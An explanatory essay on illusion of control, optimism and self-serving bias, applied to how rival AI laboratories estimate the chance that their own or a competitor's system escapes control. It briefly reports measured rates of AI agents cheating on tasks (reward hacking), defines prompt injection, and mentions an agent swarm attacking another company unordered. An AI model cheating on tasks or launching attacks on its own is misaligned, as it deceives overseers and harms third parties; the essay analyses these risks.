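# Trusting one's own risky technology and fearing a rival's: illusion of control, self-serving bias and AI

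## What it means to judge one's own technology against a rival's

People often judge a hazard to be smaller when they control it, and they often excuse in themselves what they blame in others. Psychologists have studied these tendencies since the 1970s, mostly in students and members of the public, under names such as illusion of control, unrealistic optimism and self-serving bias. States and companies that build dangerous technology seem to behave similarly, trusting their own reactors, weapons or artificial intelligence (AI) and worrying about their rivals'. It is hard to tell whether these biases explain the worry, because fear of a rival can also be justified.

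Suppose the managers of an AI laboratory, A, estimate a 2% chance that their own advanced system will escape human control within the next year and a 10% chance that a rival laboratory B's system will. B's managers estimate 2% for their own system and 10% for A's. A system's true chance of escape is the share of laboratories that would lose control of it within the year if a great many ran it behind the same safeguards. Each laboratory's ranking is right only if its own system has the lower true chance, so at most one of the rankings can be right. If the true chances are equal, both are wrong.

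The figures alone are not enough to conclude that both laboratories judge themselves too favorably, as a few possible scenarios show.

| True chances | What A's managers get wrong | What B's managers get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A 2%, B 10% | nothing | both figures |
| A 10%, B 2% | both figures | nothing |
| A 10%, B 10% | the figure for their own system | the figure for their own system |
| A 2%, B 2% | the figure for B's system | the figure for A's system |

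Suppose the managers of A and B each put the risk from their own system at 2% and the risk from the rival's at 10%. These four estimates are compatible with very different true risks. If both true risks are 10%, each side underestimates its own. If both are 2%, each side judges itself correctly but overestimates its rival's risk, which is a different error that needs a different remedy. If A's true risk is 2% and B's is 10%, A's managers are right about both systems, even though they sound as self-serving as B's. The true risks could also lie outside the quoted figures. If they were 30% for A and 40% for B, A's managers would rank the two systems correctly but badly underestimate both risks.

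### Accidents and hostile use

The 2% and the 10% are estimates of likelihood, which is one half of perceived risk. Perceived risk is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, as opposed to its measured frequency and severity. Health psychologists use the same pair. *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* treats people's precautions as resting on how likely they believe an adverse event is and how severe they believe it would be. Two managers could agree on 10% and still perceive very different risks, if one pictures a system that engineers shut down within the hour and the other pictures one that copies itself beyond anyone's reach.

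The kind of harm they have in mind also matters. Accident danger is the chance that a technology harms people without its owner intending it, including when an AI system escapes its developer's control. Hostile-use danger is the chance that the owner deliberately uses the technology against you. This distinction is a narrower version of the one that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described as prevailing in the field. There, "misuse risks" cover any unethical use by anybody, and "accident risks" are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. The standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

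Some AI researchers dislike this division. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk), one participant took the complaint to be that much of the danger may come from negligence, which causes harm nobody intends and so falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked there that calling a product's failure an accident doesn't clear the company of blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and blame Boeing for them. The definition used here depends on the owner's intention, regardless of blame, so accident danger includes negligent failures and attacks that an AI system launches on its own. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes several such attacks by different laboratories' systems, including one in July 2026 by a swarm of OpenAI's agents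 on the AI company Hugging Face. For Hugging Face this was much like a hostile act, but OpenAI had not ordered it.

It can be reasonable to fear a rival's weapon more when the danger is hostile use. In *Constructing International Politics*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (1995) observed that 500 British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than 5 North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. He was arguing against neorealists, who explain the behaviour of states by the distribution of material power. In his view, a count of warheads explains nothing until one knows how the parties regard each other. An American who fears the 5 more than the 500 is not making a mistake, because the owner's intentions are part of the danger.

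None of this applies to accidents. A faulty switch could set off a British warhead as well as a North Korean one, however friendly the British government is. If every warhead had the same small chance of going off by mistake, the British arsenal would produce about a hundred accidents for each North Korean one. The chances are probably not the same. A poor or secretive state may store its weapons badly and train its crews badly, and then its warheads deserve more fear on this count too. But evidence that a state is hostile is not evidence that its storage or training is bad. This is easy to miss because hostility makes people pessimistic in general. Wendt describes the security dilemma as a condition in which states distrust one another so much that they make worst-case assumptions about each other's intentions, and people used to making such assumptions may well extend them to a rival's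 engineering.

With AI, better control over a system would lower the danger of accidents but make hostile use more practical, because a rival can use the system as a weapon only as long as it does what the rival wants. Hindustan Times reported that a post on the Chinese platform WeChat, purportedly by an engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, likened a superintelligent AI in the hands of the American company Anthropic to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. That is a fear of hostile use, since it assumes that the system works and does what its maker wants. An American engineer who answered that Chinese safeguards are weak would be talking about accidents, and both engineers could be right.

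### The own-rival gap

The own-rival gap is the accident danger a party sees in a rival's technology minus the accident danger it sees in its own. It is 8 percentage points for the managers of laboratory A (10 minus 2) and also 8 for the managers of laboratory B. Research on health risks uses the same arithmetic. In *Anyone but Me*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, participants estimated the probability of infection for themselves and for a random person similar to themselves, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. Unlike the random person, who stands for an average, laboratory B is a particular place that may be better or worse than most.

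The gap can be zero or negative. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing Axios, reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have raised concerns that their own companies' most advanced unreleased models could become too capable to release safely. The gap people state may also differ from the one they believe. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute grants that many in the industry are sincere in their fears and points out that the same fears suit large American companies that face cheaper Chinese competitors. If a manager says 10% in public but thinks 4%, psychology can help explain the belief, but it is less help in explaining the decision to announce 10%.

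There are four competing explanations for why A's managers believe their system is safer than B's. They may be under an illusion of control, overestimating how much their own decisions and shutdown procedures govern the outcome. They may be optimistic about themselves, judging their own chance of harm to be lower than the facts or a fair comparison with others allow, whether or not they have any means of control. They may explain failures in a biased way, blaming their own mishap on a contractor's slip and a similar mishap at B on recklessness, so that they come to see B's record as worse. Or they may not be biased at all, because they know things about their own system that they cannot know about B's, or because their system really is safer.

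Two rivals can each judge the other's technology riskier because each knows more about its own. Suppose that laboratories A and B both have systems with a true risk of 2%, and that public information suggests 10% for a typical laboratory. A's managers have inspected their own safeguards and correctly estimate 2%. They have not seen B's, so they assume 10%. B's managers do the same. Each side overestimates the other's risk, though neither has reasoned badly from the evidence it had.

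However, ignorance cannot justify all the laboratories' estimates at once. If the average risk across the industry really is 10%, the self-assessments of well-informed managers should also average 10%. When nearly every laboratory reports 2% for itself and 10% for the others, either the self-assessments are too low or the supposed average is too high. The managers could have noticed this by comparing their estimates.

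Real differences in safety are just as possible, but they depend partly on the rivalry itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that discussing risks in terms of accidents and misuse covers only the last link in the chain of causes. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The danger of an accident therefore depends partly on how hard an organisation is racing. A's managers may be right that haste makes B's system dangerous, but if A and B are in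 the same race, A is subject to much of the same haste.

### What would count as evidence of bias

A gap between how people judge their own technology and a rival's can arise with or without bias, so the gap alone does not show bias. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about health and life risks in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. Because of statistical artefacts, unbiased answers can produce the pattern that researchers commonly read as optimism. To show bias, researchers need a standard for what an unbiased judge would have said, which is why Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give much weight to optimal models when they discuss how to measure bias. In practice, researchers can get such a standard in two ways.

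One way to test such a judgement is to compare it with measured outcomes. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* gives the simple example of a person who overestimates their chance of winning the lottery, which can be checked against the known odds. The odds of an AI escape are unknown, and a single year reveals very little about them. If laboratory A's managers put its yearly risk of an escape at 2% and laboratory B's managers put it at 10%, a year without an escape at A is 98% likely on the first estimate and 90% likely on the second. Telling the estimates apart takes many comparable cases, and no such record exists for advanced AI. At a yearly risk of 10%, 29 independent laboratory-years would pass without an escape less than one time in twenty, whereas at 2% they would do so more than half the time.

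Researchers can instead measure milder failures, which happen more often. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the same private tests on many developers' models and publishes the results. One test covers 25 scenarios and measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete a task, which is called reward hacking. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Measured behaviour therefore differs widely between models, so the innocent explanation remains possible.

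The same results also make it hard to say which laboratory is safer. Scores vary more among Google's models than between Google's best model and OpenAI's. The ranking changes with the test, and two Google models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Cheating on a task is very different from escaping, and a laboratory could score well on one and badly on the other. These figures can therefore discredit a loose claim that "their models misbehave and ours do not", but they cannot confirm or refute the 2% or the 10%.

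The other standard compares people's judgements of the same object under two ownership labels, so it does not depend on outcomes. Any difference in the judgements must come from the label. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told half of 403 American adults about "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half about "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise identical. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire and then talked to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those given the Chinese label trusted the system's benevolence and integrity less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is a small effect. A person drawn at random from the American-label group would give a higher score than one from the Chinese-label group about 57% of the time. Trust in the system's competence was about the same under both labels.

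The label changed judgements of good will but not of competence, a split that resembles the one between hostile use and accidents. The resemblance is loose because participants did not rate how likely the system was to cause harm, and the good-will scale included an item on whether it was "likely reliable", which sounds more like a question about accidents.

A label effect is also weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because a label can carry information. Someone who knows nothing about a product except its country of origin may reasonably use the country as a clue. Researchers can address this by running the experiment in both rival countries. Suppose American participants expect more accidents from the system with the Chinese label, and Chinese participants expect more from the one with the American label. The accident rates don't depend on who estimates them, so at least one group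 must be wrong. This test doesn't work for judgments of good will. A Chinese company may really wish Chinese users better than American ones, so both groups could be right to distrust the other country's product.

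## The illusion of control

A manager's confidence in a shutdown procedure is an illusion only if the procedure achieves less than the manager thinks, so there has to be some way of measuring what it achieves. Psychologists measure control by comparing what happens when a person acts with what happens when the person does not:

control = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Psychologists define contingency as the probability of an outcome when a person acts minus its probability when they don't. It is 1 when the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it, and 0 when the action doesn't change the outcome's probability.

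Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, give the example of an elevator's "door close" button that no longer works. People who are late for a meeting hammer on it even if they know this. Suppose a commuter presses such a button on 100 rides, and the doors close within five seconds on 80 of them. On another 50 rides she leaves it alone, and the doors close within five seconds on 40. Her control is the difference between the two rates, 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. But the doors usually close soon after she presses the button, so it seems to work. She could find out that it does nothing only by comparing those rides with the ones on which she didn't press it.

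In experiments where people pressed a button and judged how far they controlled a light, their estimates depended on how often the light came on and had little to do with how much the button affected it. Clark and Wohl add that people overestimate their control more when they act often and when good outcomes are common. Managing a hazard often meets both conditions, because the people in charge take precautions every day and most days pass without an accident whatever anyone does.

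### Langer's experiments

The psychologist Ellen Langer, who named the effect, defined it in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability warrants. This differs slightly from overestimating one's influence. A gambler who thinks ticket number 7 is lucky overestimates his chance of winning, but he needn't believe that he affects the draw.

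Langer suspected that people become overconfident in games of chance that look like games of skill. In her best-known experiment, office workers could buy $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven of them chose their own card, and the experimenter gave each of another 26 a card matching one chosen by someone in the first group. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked the owners to name a price. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Both groups asked for more than a ticket's average value of $1, but the first asked for more than four times as much as the second.

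Another of her experiments tested the effect of involvement. Some participants learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket one at a time, over successive days, while others learned all three on the day they bought it. On the day of the draw, the experimenter offered everybody a ticket in a different lottery with clearly better odds. The old ticket was kept by 64% of those who had learned their numbers gradually and 32% of the others. The gradual learners were also more confident that their ticket would win. Their decision to keep it is the more worrying result, because they turned down a better chance.

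The remaining features Langer identified were familiarity and competition. Chodzyńska (2020) describes the familiarity experiment, a raffle in which each participant received one of 26 tickets. People were less willing to exchange tickets with familiar symbols than tickets with unfamiliar ones. To study competition, Langer had participants cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous, though the opponent's manner could not affect the cards.

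Prices and exchanges are indirect evidence of what people believe. Someone who picked a card may simply like the football player on it. People also tend to want more for something once they own it, and they may fear that a ticket they sell will win, especially if they chose it themselves. Clark and Wohl think several of these motives are at work, and none of them requires a false belief about the odds. The experiment on involvement is less open to this objection because participants also said how confident they were.

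Langer and Jane Roth also studied how the order of successes affects people's judgment. Participants predicted 30 coin tosses, with feedback rigged so that everyone appeared to be right half the time. Those whose correct guesses came early overestimated how many they had got right and expected to do better in future. Forty percent of participants thought practice would improve their guessing. Eben et al. registered their plans in advance and repeated the experiment online with 289 participants. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that attempt as successful, but with a smaller effect than expected, and a second experiment from the same team as mixed.

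### Intention and connection

Langer explained the illusion by saying that people mistake chance for skill. *Illusions of control, underestimations, and accuracy* (Thompson, Armstrong and Thomas, 1998) proposes a more general explanation. People usually cannot calculate how much an outcome depends on their actions, so they use a rule of thumb, the control heuristic. They feel in control if they intended the outcome and it seems connected to what they did.

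The rule of crediting ourselves with a result when we intended it and acted just before it works well in everyday life. Someone who wants light, flips a switch and sees the lamp come on is right to think they turned it on. The rule fails in gambling because gamblers always intend to win and do something just before the result appears. Craps players throw the dice hard when they want high numbers. Some slot machines have a button for stopping the reels, although the machine determines the result when the reels start to spin. Clark and Wohl report that players who win after pressing the button can feel strongly that they caused the win.

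Neither consideration involves the second term of the formula, the probability of the outcome without the action. That explains why the commuter keeps pressing the button and why some situations encourage the illusion more than others. According to Thompson's later article *Illusions of Control*, people are especially prone to it when they are personally involved, when the setting is familiar, when they know beforehand which outcome they want and when they focus on successes. Knowing the desired outcome matters because people can hardly intend a result if they do not know beforehand what counts as a good one.

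The heuristic can also make people underestimate their control. An engineer might change the specification of a valve and cause a leak two years later. Because she didn't intend the leak and it came so long after her change, the heuristic would give her little sense of having controlled it. If Thompson is right, we should expect people to feel more responsible for the accident-free days they were aiming for than for the slow, unintended failures they cause.

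An illusion of control is not always harmful. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on severe anxiety. Some patients had a dial that they believed could reduce the gas. The dial did nothing, but those patients panicked less. The illusion helped them because their fear was part of the harm. A useless dial would also comfort someone who fears an explosion, but it would not make the explosion less likely.

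### Control by proxy and the effect of power

People can also feel in control through somebody else, which psychologists call control by proxy. Colleagues who pool their money for a lottery, for instance, may let whoever has won most often pick the numbers, and replace that person after enough losses. Leaving a medical decision to a doctor is sensible because the doctor knows more about medicine, but nobody knows more about a random draw. The colleagues behave as if luck were a personal quality, a belief that Wohl and Enzle studied in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002). Wohl and Enzle found that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought themselves more likely to win. In further experiments, participants acted as though they could pass their luck on to a wheel of fortune.

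Most people with authority over a dangerous technology control it through other people. A minister doesn't operate the reactor and a chief executive doesn't write the monitoring software, so they are mainly trusting their staff. That trust may be well founded, because engineers have skills that people picking lottery tickets lack. We can therefore learn little about ministers from the experiments on luck, except that people can feel in control without touching anything.

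Power may by itself produce a feeling of control. Nathanael Fast, Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues reported three experiments in *Illusory Control*. In two of them they made some participants feel powerful, and in the third they gave people the role of manager or subordinate. Participants with power thought they had more control over outcomes that were beyond their reach. This sense of control statistically accounted for part of the effect of power on optimism. The Association for Psychological Science's press release about the research, *Power and the Illusion of Control*, mentions chief executives who overestimate their ability to make mergers profitable, but the experiments didn't study chief executives.

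The evidence on power is also thin. No direct replication of the three experiments seems to exist. Researchers often make people feel powerful in a laboratory by having them recall an occasion when they had power over somebody, and others have failed to reproduce effects obtained this way. Lammers et al. suggest that the method depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested a claim that feeling powerful improves people's golf. After several well-powered experiments, they concluded that feeling powerful may do little or nothing for motor skills, though they tested performance rather than perceived control. The criticism of the recall method doesn't apply to the experiment with managers and subordinates, but one experiment is not enough to conclude that holding high office distorts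 officials' judgment of their own weapons or machines.

### How robust is the illusion?

Stefan and David's *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013) gives the best single estimate of the size of the effect. They pooled experiments on factors that psychologists believe induce the illusion, and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 67% chance that a person exposed to such a factor will show more of the illusion than a person who isn't.

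The narrow interval describes an average over experiments that measured very different things. Stefan and David warn that the underlying phenomena may differ. The price of a lottery ticket and a rating of one's influence over a light, for example, could rise for different reasons. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular cue, and it could be too high if psychologists mostly published experiments that found an effect.

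In 1995, Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber reported that they had tried to reproduce Langer's result and a related one in four experiments, all without success. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes their suspicion that the two positive reports they knew of might be exceptions among many unpublished failures. They also allowed that the effect might exist but be highly volatile. Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec also had trouble reproducing the effect with coin tosses and dice.

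Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, settled much of that question with 17 preregistered experiments on 10,825 participants. In the first seven, participants who chose their lottery options were no more confident and no more willing to bet than those who received random ones. In one, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number from one to six, and those who chose the number and those who didn't both bet 21 cents on average. Choosing among identical-looking chocolates didn't make people expect a tastier one either.

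Klusowski and colleagues tested whether bets were sensitive enough to detect the illusion by giving some participants real control, and found that the bets did respond to it. When all six numbers had the same 35% chance of winning, participants bet 18 cents whether or not they chose their number. When the chances ranged from 10% for the number one to 60% for the number six, choosers could pick the best number, and they bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for those who didn't choose.

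The experimenters did find an effect when they asked people directly for probabilities. In one experiment, a computer hid a dollar in one of three identical boxes. People who chose a box put the chance that it held the dollar at 35.6% on average, and people with a randomly assigned box put it at 32.1%. But this difference could arise even if choosing changed no one's beliefs. Participants might believe from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. If they choose, they take the middle box and report 50%. If the computer assigns them a box, they report 50% a third of the time and 25% otherwise, which averages 33%, even though their beliefs are the same.

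To test this, Klusowski and colleagues asked some participants for their estimates before they had a box. The probability that people gave their favourite box was no higher after choosing than before. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 participants. Although participants had read that the chances were equal, 20.7% gave the boxes unequal chances before any selection, 22.2% after a random selection and 22.0% after a choice. Such beliefs were more common among people with other superstitions, such as belief in horoscopes, and among those with more severe gambling problems.

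Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they object that this framing oversimplifies Langer's theory, in which choice was only one factor. People who play their children's birthdays in the lottery believed those numbers were special before they filled in the ticket, and that belief matters to gambling researchers whatever its source. Klusowski and colleagues didn't test competition or involvement that grows over several days, so those parts of Langer's work still rest on roughly the same small, old experiments.

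Existing beliefs can also explain why rivals each trust their own system. Suppose laboratories A and B trust different kinds of safeguard, and each installs the kind it trusts. Each will then judge its own system safer. Neither is under the illusion that its choice made the system safe, and each would have ranked the two designs the same way before building anything. Whichever laboratory is mistaken needs evidence about safeguards, and warning its managers about the illusion of control wouldn't help.

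### Operators with partial control

Lottery players have no control, so any mistake they make about it has to be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argued that psychologists had created the impression of a general bias by studying mostly situations of this kind. In three studies, they found that people who had a great deal of control underestimated it. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one of their tasks, in which mouse clicks gave participants 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% control. Gino and colleagues suggest that people estimate their control imperfectly, so they tend to overestimate it when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot.

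These data call for caution. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators disclose who handled the data for their joint papers, Don Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that he never had the raw data. Researchers had by then questioned the data in several of her other papers. Moore and others have since repeated the second of the three studies directly, and he reports that the results largely match the original, which makes the finding more credible.

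An operator of a dangerous technology usually has partial control over it. Suppose a system would cause an accident in 10% of years without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 80% of those accidents, leaving an annual risk of 2%. Measured as the difference in the probability of staying safe, the operator's control is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08, which sounds negligible. But the operator is also right to say "we prevent most accidents". When harms are rare, people can therefore disagree about how much control somebody has because one means the difference in probability and the other means the share of accidents prevented.

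To see how imperfect estimation would affect the second figure, suppose everyone knows that the risk without safeguards is 10%. People who know nothing about the safeguards would guess that they prevent 50% of accidents, and evidence moves people part of the way from that guess to the truth. An operator who knows the system well moves 60% of the way, and a rival who sees little of it moves 20%. These numbers are invented.

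| Accidents the safeguards really prevent | True risk | Operator's estimate for own system | Operator's estimate for an identical rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

With good safeguards, the operator overestimates the risks of both systems and thinks the rival's is more dangerous, while with poor ones, the operator underestimates both risks and thinks the rival's system is safer. An illusion of control would make operators too optimistic about their own systems in both cases. Judging the rival more dangerous is therefore better evidence of that illusion in an operator with poor safeguards than in one with good safeguards. This test depends on the assumption about the starting guess, though. If people assume the worst about anyone they can't inspect, the rival will look more dangerous in both cases.

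Real skill does not protect people from overconfidence. Clark and Wohl note that poker players and sports bettors, whose knowledge does affect their results, still overrate their skill, as do stock traders. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues tested traders in London investment banks in 2003. The traders tried to raise a line on a screen with three keys, which had no effect, though the researchers had told them they might. Those who thought they had done well tended to be worse at managing risk, contribute less to profits and earn less. The study shows that experienced professionals differ a good deal in how easily they believe they are in control. It doesn't show that the illusion made them bad traders, since poor judgment could have caused both the illusion and the poor results.

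Clark and Wohl also report that instructions encouraging analytical thinking reduced the illusion in experiments where people judged whether their actions worked. A commuter can test her button by not pressing it for a week, but the operator of a dangerous system cannot switch off the safeguards for a year. The second term of the formula, what happens without the safeguards, therefore stays mostly unobserved. Operators have to estimate it from simulations, drills, near misses in which a safeguard happened to be off, or similar systems that never had one. They cannot tell from their own accident-free record alone whether the safeguards work, just as a commuter who presses the button on every ride cannot tell whether it does anything.

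## Why hazards under one's own control seem safer

Langer's participants were hoping to win something, so her experiments leave open whether control also makes a danger seem smaller. An early clue came from the American engineer Chauncey Starr, who compared the deaths various activities caused with their benefits. In 1969 he concluded that the public seemed willing to accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as electric power generation.

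Starr's method, known as revealed preferences, assumes that the risks people have tolerated in the past show what they find acceptable. He plotted the death rate of each activity against its benefit in dollars, and the curve for voluntary activities lay about a thousand times higher than that for involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, pointed out that the involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr placed that point arbitrarily.

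Starr had suggested that accepted risk grows with the third power of benefit. When Otway and Cohen refitted his curves by computer, accepted risk grew with roughly the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities and the power of 1.8 for voluntary ones. The curves cross, so no single ratio describes the distance between them. Doubling the benefit would shrink the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk by a factor of about 18. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative, though they agreed that personal control and the freedom to avoid a risk seem to matter.

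Even a reliable ratio would only measure what people tolerate. Mountaineers may know exactly how dangerous climbing is and go anyway because they love it. To learn whether they underestimate the danger, researchers have to ask them.

### Rating thirty hazards

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study of how members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged risks. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated it with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). In both studies, some participants ranked 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice as risky as the least risky one.

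All participants then rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. For control, they judged how far a person could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". For dread, they judged whether people had learned to live with the risk calmly or had a gut fear of it. Other scales covered how voluntary, how new and how well understood the risk was.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Control (7 = controllable) | Voluntariness (1 = voluntary) | Dread (7 = dreaded) |
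|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.92 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.19 | 5.08 | 5.28 |
| Smoking | 56 | 5.03 | 1.66 | 2.69 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.68 | 2.88 | 4.49 |
| Swimming | 22 | 5.56 | 1.65 | 1.88 |
| X-rays | 20 | 3.52 | 3.86 | 2.49 |

Hazards that people rate as more controllable don't consistently get lower risk ratings. Swimming scores high on control and low on risk, but smoking and handguns score high on both. Across all 30 hazards, the correlation between control and perceived risk was −0.04 in 1978, which is practically zero. It was about −0.16 in the 2013 averages, and it vanishes when nuclear power is excluded. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight characteristics constant, an extra point of control was associated with 14.7 more points of risk. That estimate is fragile because it is based on nine overlapping characteristics and only 30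 hazards.

People mostly think they can control the hazards they take on voluntarily, and ratings of control and voluntariness correlated at 0.80 in 2013. Factor analysis is used to find a few dimensions underlying such overlaps. It combines the nine scales into one new scale that captures as much of the variation among the hazards as possible, and then into a second, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. An original scale's "loading" on a new scale is the correlation between the two.

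Two dimensions captured about 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. Researchers usually call them unknown risk, which is high for new, delayed and poorly understood hazards, and dread risk, which is high for catastrophic and deadly ones. Control loaded mainly on unknown risk in 1978 (−0.83, compared with −0.24 on dread risk) but mainly on dread risk in 2013 (−0.88, compared with −0.34 on unknown risk). Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both samples were too small for a quantitative comparison.

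Greater dread did go with higher perceived risk in 1978 (a correlation of 0.64), so a lack of control might make a hazard seem riskier by making it more frightening. For nuclear power, though, expectations of disaster explain the perceived risk better. *Rating the Risks*, an early article from the same line of research, reported that almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about one in two million per year. According to the article, these expectations explain much or all of the difference between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll.

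In the same research, experts' risk scores closely followed annual deaths and had no relation to control, dread or any of the other characteristics. But the experts were judging a long list of hazards, from swimming to surgery, and nobody asked them about a plant they ran themselves.

### Driver and passenger

Cigarettes and reactors differ in many ways besides control. Psychologists have used cars for a better test, which keeps the hazard the same and changes only who controls it.

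In 1993 Frank McKenna, a psychologist at Reading University, tested why most drivers think accidents happen to other people. General optimism would lead them to expect to be safer than average both as drivers and as passengers, while an illusion of control would lead them to expect this only as drivers. McKenna's participants thought they were less likely than average to have an accident as drivers but not as passengers, which favours the illusion of control. In *Taming the driver*, McKenna reviewed his group's later research and described drivers' overestimates of their own skill as nearly universal across ages, sexes and cultures. In *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relation to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, Doğan (2006) found that 307 Turkish drivers also rated the risk differently when they imagined themselves as drivers and as passengers, and interpreted the difference as an illusion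 of control.

People may judge risk differently on real journeys than on imagined ones. *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (2020) reports a study in which 13 drivers and 10 passengers travelled a 180 km route and rated the risk at thirteen places, while another 14 people rated the same places from video. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the video observers the highest. The groups were very small, and the journeys differed because a research assistant drove the passengers. The drivers may also have reported less risk because they had actually reduced it, for example by slowing down before a dangerous bend.

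Horswill and McKenna, in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed traffic videos to 96 drivers and told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. The groups didn't differ significantly in following distance, how small a gap in traffic they would accept or when they would overtake.

One significant result out of four is modest evidence, because four independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one significant difference about 19% of the time even if imagining had no effect. Hammond and Horswill's *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour* adds some support. It found that drivers who like being in control chose faster speeds and smaller gaps than drivers who care less about it. But the study compared different kinds of people, and those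 who want control may also enjoy risk.

The speeds people choose in the laboratory probably have some bearing on real driving. *The development, validation, and application of a video-based technique* (1999) reported that speeds chosen in a video test of this kind were associated with people's involvement in speed-related accidents. Drivers who feel in control may therefore give up some safety by going faster. But choosing a higher speed doesn't necessarily mean seeing less risk. People who imagined themselves driving could have judged the danger correctly and accepted more of it, and it makes sense for a passenger who can't brake to want a slower car.

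### Control and comparative optimism

Researchers have studied risks other than driving by asking people how likely a misfortune is to happen to them and to others, and how much control they think they have over it. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) is a meta-analysis of 27 independent samples of this kind. The more control people thought they had over future events, the more they believed that bad events were less likely to happen to them than to others, and the relationship was statistically significant.

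The strength of the link between perceived control and optimism varied with participants' nationality, whether they were students, their risk status and how the researchers measured optimism. These differences matter when applying the result to officials or engineers. The link may be weaker or stronger among people who run power stations than among students, and its strength may differ between American and Chinese samples. Some researchers measure optimism with a single question, such as how one's risk compares with the average person's, while others ask for two separate estimates and subtract one from the other, as in the own-rival gap.

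These are correlations, so they don't show that feeling in control causes the optimism. An optimistic person may report both more control and less danger. Part of the optimism may also be a statistical artefact, as Harris and colleagues argue.

*Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, a literature review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, concluded that perceived control mainly changes people's estimates of their own risk and has less effect on their estimates of other people's. For laboratory A's managers, who put their own risk at 2% and B's at 10%, this means that an inflated sense of control would mainly make the 2% too low. If the 10% is too high, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as hostility or ignorance of B's safeguards.

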